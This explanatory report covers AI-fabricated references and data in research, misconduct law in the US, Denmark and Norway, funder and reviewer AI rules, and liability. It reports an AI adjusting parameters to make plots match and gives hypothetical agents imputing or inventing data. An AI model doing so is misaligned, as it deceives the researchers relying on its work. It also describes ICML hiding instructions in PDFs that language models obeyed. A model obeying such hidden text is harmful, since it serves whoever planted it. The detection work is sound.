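Doubling the penalty and doubling the chance of a sanction have the same effect in this formula, but the chance has much more room to increase. To justify 25 hours of checking with *q* at 0.016, the penalty would have to equal a loss of about 7,800 hours, or nearly four years of the author's work, which would be absurd for one bad reference. Screening every submission would do more, provided that someone then acted on the results.

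The calculation is also a reason for arXiv to penalise whole teams. If five co-authors each stand to lose 500 hours, 8 hours of checking is worthwhile for the group, although each may be tempted to leave it to the others. Most scientists presumably also care whether their papers are true and what their colleagues think, so they will check more than the formula predicts.

### Harsher penalties and slower corrections

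Vainker considers a one-year ban the "absolute minimum", arguing that retraction was enough of a deterrent when everyone in a field knew each other and reputations mattered, but that many authors no longer fear getting caught. Vainker also thinks hallucinated references often reveal that a language model did much of the thinking in a paper. BERA is more cautious. Its journals automatically screen submissions for referencing errors, and editors then decide whether to reject the paper or ask the author for corrections, depending on how severe the errors are.

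Some funders and governments now penalize researchers for retractions. India's main research agency, for instance, will soon require grant applicants to declare any retracted papers. Achal Agrawal, who lobbied for the requirement, acknowledges that it may sometimes be unfair and that punishment is only a short-term solution, but considers it necessary while institutions reward researchers for how many papers they publish.

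Sholto David, who has exposed altered images in cancer research, told Grove that such penalties could discourage universities from retracting their own bad work. This is a serious drawback. COPE asks editors to treat retraction as a correction that carries no accusation, which gives an author who made an honest mistake a reason to cooperate. If a retraction can lose the author a grant, the author has more reason to dispute every point and ask for a correction instead. David would leave punishment mainly to universities as employers, though he admits that they have failed to stop people with long records of data manipulation. He finds arXiv's ban reasonable at first glance. arXiv can at least impose a ban without making the consequences of retraction worse for anyone.

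## When AI fabrication counts as research misconduct

Unlike a retraction, a misconduct finding is a judgment about a person, and it can end a career. National rules therefore require investigators to prove the researcher's state of mind as well as the error. This requirement is awkward to apply when AI is involved, because a researcher can now publish data that the AI invented, sometimes without noticing.

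### The US federal test

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sets the misconduct rules for research funded by the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its Office of Research Integrity (ORI) oversees how universities investigate allegations. ORI announced that the current rules, HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), would apply to all institutions from 1 January 2026. To make a finding, an institution must establish four things:

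1. The researcher committed fabrication (making up data or results), falsification (manipulating or omitting data so that the record is inaccurate) or plagiarism (taking another person's ideas or words without credit).
2. This was a significant departure from the accepted practices of the relevant research community.
3. The researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.
4. The allegation is more likely true than not, a standard that lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence.

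The rules exclude honest error and differences of opinion from research misconduct. A researcher who claims honest error has to prove it, but investigators must also consider credible evidence of it when deciding whether the institution has proved misconduct.

HHS defines fabrication as making up data and then recording or reporting them. The National Science Foundation (NSF), another large federal funder, defines misconduct to include misconduct committed through AI tools, which rules out the objection that the AI system made up the data and the researcher only reported them. The University of Oregon's *Allegations of Research Misconduct/Research Integrity*, a policy that cites both the NSF and HHS regulations, similarly covers misconduct that a person commits with the help of other people, organisations or tools such as AI, as well as misconduct they commit alone.

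Accepted practice is hard to define while habits are changing quickly. Many of the researchers Xu and colleagues surveyed paste in references without checking them, so an accused author could argue that this is normal. But a common practice is not necessarily an accepted one, and committees can look at what funders expect. ORI notes that funding agencies' AI policies may inform accepted practice in some fields, and NIH (2026) has told researchers to "carefully review and confirm information is accurate".

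### Recklessness and known risks

Few researchers intend to publish something an AI system made up, so most AI cases will probably depend on whether the researcher was reckless. The previous rules, from 2005, did not define recklessness. Under the new rules, a researcher is reckless if they propose, perform, review or report research "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism".

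ORI's *State of Mind* (2026), nonbinding guidance issued in May, sets three requirements for recklessness: the researcher must have taken part in the research or reported it, known of a risk, and been indifferent to that risk. A departure from accepted practice does not prove recklessness. The fact that the researcher should have taken more care is also not enough, unless they knew of a risk "under the particular circumstances". Carelessness alone is therefore not misconduct in the United States, however bad the result.

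HHS had considered a stricter definition of recklessness, acting "without proper caution despite a known risk", according to Foley & Lardner's *Research Misconduct*. An author who knew that chatbots invent references and checked only two out of 50 would probably have been reckless under that wording, but could argue under the final wording that even a weak check is not indifference.

It is harder to say what counts as knowing about the risk. Anyone who has used a chatbot for research by 2026 has very likely heard that it can make things up. That general knowledge might be enough for fabricated references, which are a notorious problem. It seems less adequate when an agent has processed data correctly a hundred times and then alters a column. ORI's phrase about particular circumstances suggests that investigators should look for evidence more specific to the case, such as an earlier error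 by the same tool or a warning from a colleague. In the C-parameter project, Schwartz had such evidence once he caught Claude adjusting parameters to make plots match. If he had then published the remaining figures without looking at them, he would have been ignoring a risk he had seen for himself.

ORI suggests emails, file metadata, successive drafts and interviews as evidence of state of mind. For AI work, the best evidence may be the chat log, which can count against a conscientious user. Someone who asked the chatbot whether its references were real, and accepted a yes, has left a record of knowing about the risk, while someone who never thought to ask has left no such record. The rule gives researchers some reason to avoid learning how their tools fail, although training and reminders from funders make it harder to claim ignorance.

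A standard that depends on what the researcher knew will also miss a lot of bad data. In *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI*, Spector-Bagdady says unintentional fabrication, falsification and plagiarism may increase, and argues for setting standards in advance.

### ORI's guidance on generative AI

On 14 August 2026, ORI released separate guidance on generative AI that explains how to apply the existing legal test without changing it. Two detailed accounts of the guidance are the University of Arizona's *Generative AI in Research*, written for its own researchers, and *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance*, by the consultancy Ankura.

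A committee cannot base a finding on an AI detector alone. Ankura describes a detector's result as a lead that investigators must corroborate with research records, witnesses or forensic analysis. Even a perfect detector could show only that a machine produced a passage or an image, and using AI is not in itself misconduct.

Disclosure can help a researcher defend against an allegation, but it doesn't guarantee protection. For example, a researcher who clearly labels survey answers as AI-generated deceives nobody, but might still depart from accepted practice if the field expects real respondents. Journals seldom specify a penalty for omitting a disclosure statement, but ORI says that failing to disclose the use of AI to generate or process data, or describing it inaccurately, may be evidence of fabrication or falsification.

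Some tools change data without the user asking, and ORI gives the example of a smartphone camera that automatically alters images. The University of Arizona explains that if a generative AI tool alters research data, the researcher has the burden of proving that it was an honest error. That is hard without records, so the university tells its researchers to keep all their chat logs. ORI does not specify which AI material to keep, and Ankura points out that much of it may be on personal devices or other companies' platforms, where a university will struggle to recover it.

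Fabrication under the federal rules concerns data or results, so ORI does not treat every invented reference as fabrication. A reference in the introduction to a laboratory study is usually neither, so a non-existent source there may break a journal's or funder's policy without being fabrication. In a literature review, however, the references are the data, so an invented one can be the subject of a misconduct allegation. The *Lancet* audit found that false references were more common in review articles, where ORI is most likely to treat them as fabrication.

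NIH has written about references more loosely. The University of Maine's *NIH Notice* quotes a July 2025 notice, mainly about AI-written grant applications, which warns that AI use may result in "plagiarism, fabricated citations, or other kinds of research misconduct". That wording treats fabricated citations as misconduct without addressing whether they are data. An accused researcher would do better to rely on ORI, because it oversees misconduct cases and its guidance is later and more specific.

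### Two Danish rulings

Denmark has already decided cases of this kind. Its law also defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, a definition that legislators based on an American model, according to the Danish Board on Research Misconduct (Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed). But the Danish test requires intent or gross negligence, while recklessness would be enough under the American one. Danish law also excludes acts of minor importance to the research.

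The board summarises two AI rulings in its annual report, Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed's *Årsberetning 2025* (2026):

| | Grant application | Journal manuscript |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 24 February 2025 | 9 May 2025 |
| False material | Eight fictitious references | Ten fictitious passages with references |
| Where it appeared | Introduction | Introduction |
| AI use disclosed | No | No |
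| Who was responsible for that part | An outside consultancy | The accused professor |
| Fabrication | Yes | Yes |
| Fault | Neither intent nor gross negligence | At least gross negligence |
| Misconduct | No | Yes |

The false references were almost the same in number and place in the text, but the cases differed in the researchers' part in producing them. Twenty partners had worked on the grant application, and the accused researchers had neither contributed to the introduction nor been asked to. They had also reviewed the whole application before submission, as their own internal guidelines required. The board counted this review in their favour even though it missed eight non-existent works.

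The professor had used AI to produce the passages and submitted the manuscript. In both rulings, the board said that AI tools are known to generate false answers. This was a general statement about the technology, not a finding about what the professor knew. According to University Post's *When does an AI error become research misconduct?*, the board also gave weight to the professor's experience. He apologised and blamed the mistake on personal pressure and stress, which the board does not normally consider when it assesses fault.

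There is a reasonable basis for blaming a researcher who leaves an introduction to a chatbot but not one who leaves it to a consultancy. A consultancy's employees have their own duty to check the work, and its clients can rely on that to some extent. With a chatbot, nobody else has that duty, so the professor was the only person who could have checked. The outcome of the grant case is still uncomfortable, because the board found fabrication but held none of the accused researchers responsible for it.

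### The challenge to the second ruling

The board publishes its rulings anonymously, but in 2026 the newspaper *Kristeligt Dagblad* identified the professor as Hans Bonde, a sports historian who left the University of Copenhagen in January 2025. B.T.'s *Professor brugte fiktive kilder lavet af kunstig intelligens* (2026) reports that he acknowledges making mistakes but disputes that they amounted to misconduct. The journal's editor had found the false material, which included a work by a "John Doe", and Bonde withdrew the manuscript before publication.

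In November 2025, the board rejected Bonde's first request to reopen the case because it contained nothing new. University Post's *Embattled Hans Bonde seeks to reopen landmark AI ruling* describes a second request, made in September 2026, which relies on a 36-page opinion by the law professor Rasmus Grønved Nielsen. The board has confirmed receiving it but does not seem to have announced a decision. If it refuses again, Bonde can go to court.

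Much of the dispute is about whether references are data. Nielsen argues that data generally means the material under study, such as measurements or historical sources, and that background literature doesn't qualify. ORI reads a similar definition in much the same way, and under US rules the case might well have failed on this point. Thomas Riis, a law professor at the same university, replies that the Danish act's preparatory documents call for a broad reading of "data" that includes every undisclosed construction. If Riis is right about those documents, the board had good legal grounds for its reading.

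Bonde's lawyer, Jonas Christoffersen, also argues that the board had to assess his client's personal circumstances individually instead of setting them aside as a general rule. Under the US rules, by contrast, stress would not make a fabricated result an honest error, but a researcher can present mitigating factors when officials decide the consequences.

Bonde's best argument seems to be the one about seriousness. In December 2025, the board found 38 instances of plagiarism in a doctoral thesis and attributed them to at least gross negligence, but judged them to be of minor importance because they were mainly in a background chapter. In Bonde's case, it held that an introduction matters because it influences the design of the research. But his manuscript was an English adaptation of an article he had already published in Danish, so the new introduction can hardly have influenced the research.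 The board could answer that readers use an introduction to judge what a study adds, and that Bonde's contained invented text as well as invented sources.

Christoffersen also argues that such obvious nonsense could never have survived peer review. Riis rejects this, and he is surely right, because failing to check for errors reflects worse on an author when the errors are easy to see.

### Norway's test

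Norway's national appeals body for misconduct cases, Granskingsutvalget, took another approach in March 2026. A doctoral candidate and a supervisor had written two articles containing six references to non-existent works, and their institution's ethics committee had found both of them guilty of misconduct. Granskingsutvalget reversed the finding against the candidate in its ruling, *Uttalelse i klagesak*.

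Granskingsutvalget held that an introduction's account of existing knowledge is not research data as such, and that fictitious references there are at the outer edge of fabrication. They clearly count as fabrication if the claims they support have no basis in real literature, or if they misrepresent the field. The authors had since supplied real sources for most of the claims, and the corrections changed only one word of the text apart from the references. The committee therefore considered the errors closer to sloppiness, but it found the candidate negligent and recommended publishing corrected versions.

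This test is more useful than asking whether references are data, because it distinguishes a garbled citation from an invented body of evidence. It might not help Bonde, since his passages were fictitious too. One weakness is that authors can look for supporting literature after someone has caught them, and in a large field they can often find some.

The institution's committee thought it clearly likely that AI had caused the Norwegian errors, but the candidate denied using AI, and Granskingsutvalget concluded that the cause remained unclear. Explanations that don't involve AI can be hard to rule out. Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026) reports that Sweden's national committee dismissed a case against Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, over allegedly hallucinated references in a book. Dignum denied that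 the references were fabricated and said she had made "ordinary editing mistakes".

### When a supervisor is at fault

The supervisor in the Norwegian case had not written the passages with the false references, and argued that academics do not normally check their co-authors' references. Granskingsutvalget did not accept this argument, citing ICMJE's accountability criterion as a strict standard of care for every co-author. It also held that being both supervisor and co-author carries a greater duty than being only one of these. It found some negligence but no misconduct. In an earlier case, it had found a supervisor and co-author grossly negligent for failing to discover plagiarism.

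US law does not clearly impose a greater duty of this kind. Crowell & Moring's *HHS ORI Final Rule on Research Misconduct* suggests that the new definition of recklessness may make supervisors more accountable. The law-firm alert *Long-Awaited Changes to Research Misconduct Rules Have Arrived* cites a 2018 decision against a researcher named Kreipke for the principle that a principal investigator or author can be liable for recklessly permitting false material. Under ORI's guidance, though, misconduct investigators still have to show that the supervisor knew of a risk. A supervisor who never asks how a student produced an analysis is therefore not reckless for that reason alone, though they may be failing in an important duty.

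### Three invented cases

Suppose a cell biologist asks a chatbot for 20 references for the introduction to an experimental paper and pastes them in unchecked. Three don't exist. Under ORI's guidance, this is probably not fabrication, because the references are not data, and the case would end there. In a systematic review, the references would be data, and investigators would next consider the biologist's state of mind. They would have a strong case for recklessness if the biologist had found one false reference in an earlier draft, deleted it and left the rest unchecked. Without such a warning, investigators would have to argue that everyone knows chatbots invent references, and the outcome would be less certain.

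The Danish board would probably call the references in either paper fabrication. It would then consider whether there was gross negligence and whether three background references were of more than minor importance. In Norway, a lot would depend on whether real literature supported the same claims.

Suppose an agent analyses blood-pressure data from 400 patients. Forty readings are missing, so the agent fills in plausible values, and the researcher publishes the results as 400 measurements. Statisticians often estimate missing values, which is legitimate if they use a suitable method and report it. But this paper presents estimates as measurements, which meets the description of fabrication or falsification and departs from accepted practice in any field.

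The researcher's state of mind then decides the case. If the agent's log listed 40 filled-in values and the researcher read it, publishing the results was knowing misconduct. If the researcher had seen the agent do this in an earlier project and didn't check this time, the researcher was probably reckless. If there was no warning, the researcher should be able to plead honest error, but would have to prove it. If neither side proves its case, the institution can't make a finding of misconduct, because it has the burden of proving recklessness. The paper would still need correcting, and the filled-in values do far more damage to its conclusions than the three references did to the biologist's.

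Finally, suppose a doctoral student has an agent do the statistics for a paper, and the agent invents a control group. The professor who is senior author reads the manuscript, finds it plausible and approves it. If the student has mentioned that an agent did the analysis and that nobody checked it, the professor knows of a risk and reports the results anyway, which looks reckless. If the student has concealed the use of an agent, the professor is at most careless, which isn't misconduct under US rules. The investigators would assess the student separately, and concealing the agent would count against the student.

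In Norway, the professor could well be found grossly negligent, because the professor's two roles would raise the standard of care and an invented control group is much more serious than a false reference in an introduction. In Denmark, the professor might cite the grant ruling, which cleared researchers who had not written the false passages and had followed their review procedure. That defence would be weaker here because the professor was responsible for supervising the student, while the researchers in the grant case were not responsible for the consultancy's introduction.

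## Rules set by funders and universities for applicants and reviewers

Funders can hold researchers to account more easily than universities can. A university has to prove what a researcher knew before it can find them guilty of misconduct, while a funder can reject an application, stop payments or ask for money back when someone breaks the conditions of its funding.

Investigators often make a promise to their own institution before the institution makes one to the funder. The University of California, San Francisco's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* (2026) requires principal investigators to certify that an NIH application represents their own ideas and that AI did not substantially develop the application or any section of it. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) accepts an institution's applications only after the institution's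 legal representative has signed a pledge by hand. Under NSFC's *2026年度国家自然科学基金项目指南*, its guide for 2026 applicants, the institution must also check that each application is authentic, complete and lawful.

Each time a university draws on a grant, it certifies that it is meeting the grant's terms. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) describes a university that failed to report an investigator's long absence. During that absence, the university drew on three NSF grants more than 90 times, making a false certification each time. It returned over $402,000, although the Department of Justice declined to prosecute. The case did not involve AI, but it shows why a university might worry about what its researchers certify.

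### The NIH rules

NIH (2025) introduced its current rules after finding evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. Since 25 September 2025, it has not considered an application to be the applicants' original work if AI substantially developed the whole application or any section. NIH confirmed in a May 2026 reminder that it will not consider such applications. Researchers may still use AI for "limited aspects or in specific circumstances", and NIH does not plan to raise concerns about responsible use.

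NIH also limits each investigator to six applications a year. Resubmissions count towards the limit, but applications for training and conference grants generally do not. The year follows NIH's review calendar, so UCSF tells its researchers that the 2027 limit covers due dates from 25 May 2026 to 7 May 2027.

The limit makes mass production much less rewarding. If each application has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of winning at least one grant with *n* applications is

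1 − 0.9ⁿ

which is 47% for six applications and 98.5% for 40. Forty hurried applications would probably have a lower chance each, but the incentive is clear. NIH can enforce the limit by counting, without working out who wrote what. It expects the limit to affect relatively few investigators.

If NIH detects AI use after making an award, it may refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity for a possible misconduct investigation. It may "simultaneously" disallow costs, withhold future awards, or suspend or terminate the grant. An investigator could therefore lose the funding before anyone has proved recklessness.

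### What "substantially developed" could mean

NIH has not set a threshold for "substantially developed" by AI. It says it is concerned with whether the ideas are original, but it also says it will use detection technology, which can only assess the wording.

A flag from an AI-text detector would be poor grounds, on its own, for rejecting an application or ending a grant. Suppose one investigator works out a hypothesis and a study design over several years, then has a chatbot turn the notes into prose. Another gets a hypothesis and a design from a chatbot and writes the application unaided. A detector would probably flag the first application and miss the second, although the second investigator contributed fewer of the ideas.

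Read strictly, the rule about sections would disqualify an otherwise original application just because AI wrote a routine description of the laboratory's equipment. NIH presumably doesn't intend this, but an investigator who has to certify compliance can't be sure.

A better test would be to ask applicants about the main choices in the proposal, such as why they picked this hypothesis and what alternatives they rejected. Early drafts and chat logs could support their answers. An applicant could learn to defend an idea that came from a machine, so the test wouldn't prove originality, but it would at least show that the applicant is answerable for the plan. But interviewing every applicant would be expensive. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, is introducing in-person checks such as interviews only for higher-risk awards, as part of changes it began in October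 2026.

### Other funders' rules for applicants

Several other large funders give applicants more freedom. NSF's position is in its *Notice to Research Community* (2023), and the British rules are in UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*. The European Research Council (ERC, 2023), which funds research that scientists propose themselves, last updated its position in March 2026. ERA-LEARN's *What are the European Commission's recommendations on the use of AI tools* summarises the Commission's approach to its wider research programmes.

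| Funder | Limit on AI help | What applicants should do |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | No application or section substantially developed by AI | Describe how they used AI |
| NSF | No general limit | Answer for accuracy; NSF encourages a declaration |
| UKRI | No application or section generated without human involvement | Declare substantive use |
| European Commission | No restriction | Check for errors that AI introduced |
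| ERC | No general limit | Take full and sole responsibility as author |
| NSFC | No application generated directly by AI | Verify AI-supplied information and references; declare all use |

The ERC treats help from AI much like help from another person, and neither relieves the author of responsibility. Its president, Maria Leptin, called a ban on writing proposals with AI "unpoliceable", according to Science|Business' *AI has a place in research, but not in evaluation* (2024). That is a strong objection to NIH's rule on AI-developed applications, though not to its limit on the number of applications.

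UKRI and NIH differ most over the use of AI to generate ideas. UKRI evidently allows it, since it lists help with generating ideas and hypotheses among the uses that applicants could declare. NIH might reject a proposal developed this way as unoriginal. UKRI also promises that declaring AI use will not affect the assessment, and forbids assessors to speculate about whether an applicant used AI. This should make applicants less afraid to be honest about using it.

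If UKRI learns that an allegation of misconduct involving AI has been upheld, even in part, it can indefinitely bar the researcher from applying for funding, end their current funding and reclaim unspent money from their institution. Unlike NIH, UKRI ties these penalties to the outcome of a misconduct case.

NSFC's rule comes closest to requiring the checking that accountability is supposed to produce. Applicants who use generative AI to follow new research or collect references must have a human verify the results, and they may not use unverified content. An applicant who submits 50 AI-collected references without checking them breaks this rule even if all 50 are real. NSFC is unlikely to discover the breach unless a reference is false, so violations are hard to detect, as they are under the other rules.

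NSFC also requires applicants to write their own applications. In a case reported in its *国家自然科学基金委员会有关案件通报* (2026), it revoked a grant, recovered the money and barred the applicant for five years for buying a ghostwritten application from a company. NSFC could presumably treat an AI-written application as severely, but using a chatbot doesn't necessarily leave a contract or invoice for investigators to find.

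### Why funders restrict AI in peer review

Reviewers of grant proposals face tighter rules than applicants, for two reasons. Proposals contain unpublished ideas, which a reviewer may expose by pasting them into a chatbot. Better security could remove that risk, but funders also choose reviewers for their own judgement, which a reviewer doesn't supply by getting a verdict from a machine.

ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) bars reviewers from asking AI for a summary to avoid reading the whole proposal, or for a first draft of the review, even if they intend to rewrite it. This applies even when the model runs on the reviewer's own computer and no data leave it. Reviewers may use AI to search for background on the topic, and to polish or translate their reviews as long as they disclose no personal data or parts of the proposal. They may also have a secure local tool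 expand their bullet points into paragraphs, provided it adds no new judgements.

American funders have relied more on confidentiality. NSF prohibits reviewers from uploading proposals to "non-approved" tools, and treats information that leaves its firewall this way as entering the public domain. According to SSTI, NIH banned reviewers from using AI in their critiques in 2023 for a similar reason, arguing that nobody could guarantee where the data would go. If either agency supplied a secure tool, it would need another reason to stop reviewers using it. UKRI would not, because it already forbids assessors to use AI to understand, summarise or evaluate an application.

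The argument about judgement is convincing when a reviewer starts from an AI's draft. The reviewer may fall into automation bias, accepting the draft when their own judgement should overrule it. An applicant who then asks why the proposal failed may get reasons that the reviewer never really had. The argument is less convincing when the AI only checks a finished review. The ERC also forbids reviewers to ask an AI whether a finished review has missed anything important, on the ground that deciding what matters is part of the reviewer's job. This is consistent with its ban on any outside help in evaluation. But a reviewer who has read the proposal could check each of the AI's suggestions against it, and forbidding such checks could let a serious flaw go unnoticed.

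Scientific conferences have different rules on how reviewers may use language models. ICML, a machine learning conference, had two policies for reviewers in 2026. One banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them to help understand a paper and polish the review. By contrast, the ERC, a research funder, treats understanding a proposal as work that only the reviewer can do. ICLR, another machine learning conference, requires reviewers to disclose their use of language models and holds them responsible for the output.

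UKRI may eventually use AI in assessing funding applications. It plans to have AI assess past applications and compare the results with UKRI's actual decisions. No applicant's funding depends on this trial, so UKRI is not yet delegating any funding decisions to AI. Close agreement would show that AI can reproduce past panels' decisions, but not that either the AI or the panels had picked the best projects.

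### Sanctions on reviewers

The NSF Office of Inspector General, which investigates wrongdoing involving the agency's money, closed three cases about reviewers and generative AI in 2025 without further action. Its *Case Closeout Memorandum* (2025) concerned a reviewer who had reported his own AI use. Another case concerned an allegation that a reviewer used AI to write reviews for a panel, and the third involved a review for a graduate fellowship programme. In each case, the office wrote to NSF about clarifying which uses were acceptable.

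NSF was much stricter with a faculty member who showed a proposal to a student without permission, barring this person from reviewing for two years, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025). If uploading a proposal to a chatbot amounts to publishing it, as NSF maintains, uploading seems at least as serious as showing it to one student. It is unclear from the AI memoranda whether the reviewers uploaded any proposals, so the cases may not be comparable. Closing the AI cases quietly was also reasonable if the rules were unclear, but that excuse gets weaker each time NSF clarifies the rules.

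ICML imposed far more sanctions. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain how the conference caught reviewers who had agreed not to use language models:

1. The organisers made a list of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each submitted paper.
2. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, invisible to human readers, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review.
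3. They searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match.

In tests before the deadline, most models followed the instruction over 80% of the time. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the no-AI policy at 0.0001. This is far better evidence than an ordinary AI-text detector provides, because two randomly chosen phrases are very unlikely to appear together by accident.

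ICML found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, for which 506 people had used an AI model. It deleted those reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews. It also rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of the reviewers, who were reviewing in connection with their own submissions. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* says that the conference keeps a list of people who break its ethics rules and may give it to other conferences or journals on request.

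Rejecting a paper also punishes its co-authors, who may not have known how their colleague was reviewing. The penalty is easier to defend for the reviewers themselves, because ICML did not assign the no-AI policy to anyone who strongly preferred the other policy. Agarwal and colleagues punished reviewers for breaking an agreement, which is easier to establish than a failure of judgement. They did not assess the quality of the flagged reviews.

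The true number of violations was probably higher. The hidden instructions were public knowledge for most of the review period, and a reviewer could defeat them by removing the text or rewriting the output. The method mainly caught people who gave a model the PDF and pasted in its answer.

### What a university requires

The University of Arizona tells its researchers to verify all results, including those produced with the help of generative AI. They must also follow the university's data classification rules when deciding what to enter into an AI tool, and obey their funder's policies. Misconduct investigators may also look at funders' policies, so following them matters even if the funder never imposes a penalty.

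The university does not specify how to verify a result. To verify the blood-pressure study in which an agent filled in 40 missing readings, a researcher would have to compare the agent's dataset with the original measurements. Asking the agent whether it had changed anything would not be enough.

The university requires researchers to keep chat logs with their other research records. These logs can show what a researcher asked for and what the tool returned, but not whether the researcher opened the original data. Researchers who want to prove that they checked therefore also need a note of their checks. If a researcher knowingly destroys logs or other research records after learning of an allegation, federal rules treat the destruction as evidence of misconduct.

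Universities sometimes state a funder's rules more strictly than the funder does. Arizona warns that NSF may flag a project for misconduct if the proposal doesn't explain its AI use, but NSF's 2023 notice only encourages an explanation. Under NSF's definition of misconduct, quoted in Old Dominion University's *NSF has Updated it Research Misconduct guidelines on using AI*, failing to disclose AI use is not misconduct in itself. The stricter advice is sensible for a university that may have to repay a grant, but it could mislead researchers about what counts as misconduct.

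The rules also conflict over translation. Arizona treats translating a paper with AI as substantive use that authors should disclose, while UKRI treats translating an application into English as minimal use that needs no declaration. A researcher who deals with both could avoid the conflict by always disclosing translation.

### Whether the rules change behaviour

There is little good evidence that funders' rules change how researchers use AI. The Research on Research Institute found that applications to 12 funders around the world were 57% higher on average in 2025 than in 2022, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Applications for the EU's Marie Curie fellowships rose by 142%. AI probably contributed to this growth, but the totals don't show how much. They are also little help in judging NIH's rules, which took effect only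 in late September 2025.

NIH's six-application limit surely restrains anyone who would otherwise submit 40, but an investigator can comply and still have AI write all six. Limits on numbers can also be hard to introduce. The ERC announced restrictions on resubmitting proposals in 2026 and then readjusted them after researchers objected, as AERG's *On the pressures facing the evaluation of ERC grant proposals* (2026) recounts. NSFC makes institutions partly responsible for limiting applications, telling them not to set application targets or mobilise their entire staff to apply.

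The evidence on reviewers is slightly better but not very encouraging. The AACR's ban on AI-written reviews had at most a brief effect. At ICML, hundreds of reviewers used AI after explicitly accepting a rule against it, though many more might have done so without the rule. ICML put hidden phrases in every paper, so it could also count how often they appeared in reviews written under the permissive policy, but Agarwal and colleagues do not report that figure. Any difference between the two policies might also reflect differences between the reviewers under each, because reviewers had a say in which policy they worked under.

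A funder could get clearer evidence on whether expecting an interview makes applicants check their proposals. It could tell a random half of its applicants to expect an interview about their proposal, then interview a sample from both halves. If the warned applicants explained their plans better, that would suggest the warning made them check. UKRI is well placed to try this because it is already introducing interviews and works with a government-backed unit that runs experiments on research funding.

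## Who is legally liable for a false claim

A journal can retract a false paper and a funder can cut off its author's funding, but neither step compensates anyone the paper injured. To get compensation, an injured person has to find someone who is legally liable and prove the case in court.

Suppose a university researcher has an AI agent analyse patient records to find the right dose of a blood thinner for people with weak kidneys. The agent confuses two units and recommends twice the safe dose. The researcher finds the result plausible and publishes it. A hospital adopts the dose, and six patients bleed severely. The patients could sue the hospital and its doctors, but also the researcher, the university, the journal's publisher or the company that developed the agent. They could not sue the agent, which, as King points out, cannot accept legal liability or compensate anyone.

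No court seems to have ruled on who must pay when an AI-generated scientific claim does harm. Lawyers would have to argue from older cases about false statements that people wrote in books and newspapers.

### The author's duty of care

In a negligence claim, the patients would have to prove that the author owed them a duty of care, that the author failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injuries.

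Negligence may be easier to prove than research misconduct. US misconduct rules require evidence that the researcher knew of a risk, whereas negligence also covers a researcher who should have known. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that the falsehoods AI systems produce in legal work are a foreseeable engineering risk, not a random glitch. If that is also true of data analysis, a researcher who never compared the agent's figures with the original records would struggle to argue that the errors were unforeseeable.

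The duty is much harder to establish. In *Jones v. J.B. Lippincott Co* (1988), a nursing student injured herself with a hydrogen peroxide enema after consulting a textbook, and sued the publisher and one of the authors. The federal court in Maryland ruled only on the claim against the publisher. It called author liability "not firmly defined" and said it depends on the type of publication, the intended audience, causation and how foreseeable the damage was. These factors favour the six patients, because doctors are the intended readers of a dosing paper and an overdose is an obvious result of getting the dose wrong.

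*Demuth Development Corp. v. Merck & Co., Inc* (1977) is less encouraging. Demuth sold an air steriliser that used the chemical triethylene glycol. It claimed that the Merck Index, a reference work on chemicals and drugs, had misrepresented the chemical's toxicity and scared off customers. The court applied a New York test for careless statements:

1. The speaker knows, or as good as knows, that someone wants the information for a serious purpose and intends to act on it.
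2. The speaker also knows that this person will suffer injury to themselves or their property if the information is false.
3. The relationship between the two gives that person a right to rely on the speaker.

The court was willing to assume that Merck owed its readers a duty of care, but only Demuth's customers, not Demuth, had relied on the Index. The judge also feared "unlimited liability", with one momentary lapse leading to huge numbers of claims.

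The patients never read the dosing paper either. They have a better case than Demuth, which only lost business, because they were physically injured. But the author had no relationship with them and may not have known the hospital existed. A court would be more likely to find a duty if the author had advised the hospital directly.

The author would also blame the hospital for adopting a dose from a single paper. This might not clear the author, because an injury can have more than one legal cause, but it would draw the court's attention to a defendant that plainly does owe its patients a duty of care.

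### The employer and the publisher

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for an employee's negligence at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. This matters because a university can usually pay more than a researcher can. But the patients would still have to show that the researcher owed them a duty of care, because without one there was no negligence for the university to be liable for. The AI agent is not an employee, so the patients would also need to identify a person who should have caught its mistake.

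They could instead accuse the university itself of negligence, for example if it approved the agent for medical research without arranging adequate oversight. Finding the right institution may be difficult. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect research tasks to pass between people and agents at several institutions, and propose infrastructure that would track liability as the tasks move.

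Publishers have been the defendants least likely to be held liable in these cases. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom enthusiasts needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which species were safe to eat. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the publisher had no duty to investigate the book's accuracy. It also held that product liability law does not cover the ideas in a book, because liability without fault could discourage people from sharing ideas.

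A medical journal checks more than these publishers did. In the nursing case, Lippincott's editor had read the textbook only "for clarity and organization", and the company had not consulted outside reviewers. A journal does consult them, so the patients could argue that it took on responsibility for the paper's accuracy. The Ninth Circuit accepted that a publisher may take on this responsibility, and contrasted Putnam with a magazine that had examined a product and given it a seal of guarantee. The argument would probably fail, because peer review is not a guarantee and journals tell authors that they are responsible for accuracy. If it succeeded, journals could reduce their risk of liability by checking less.

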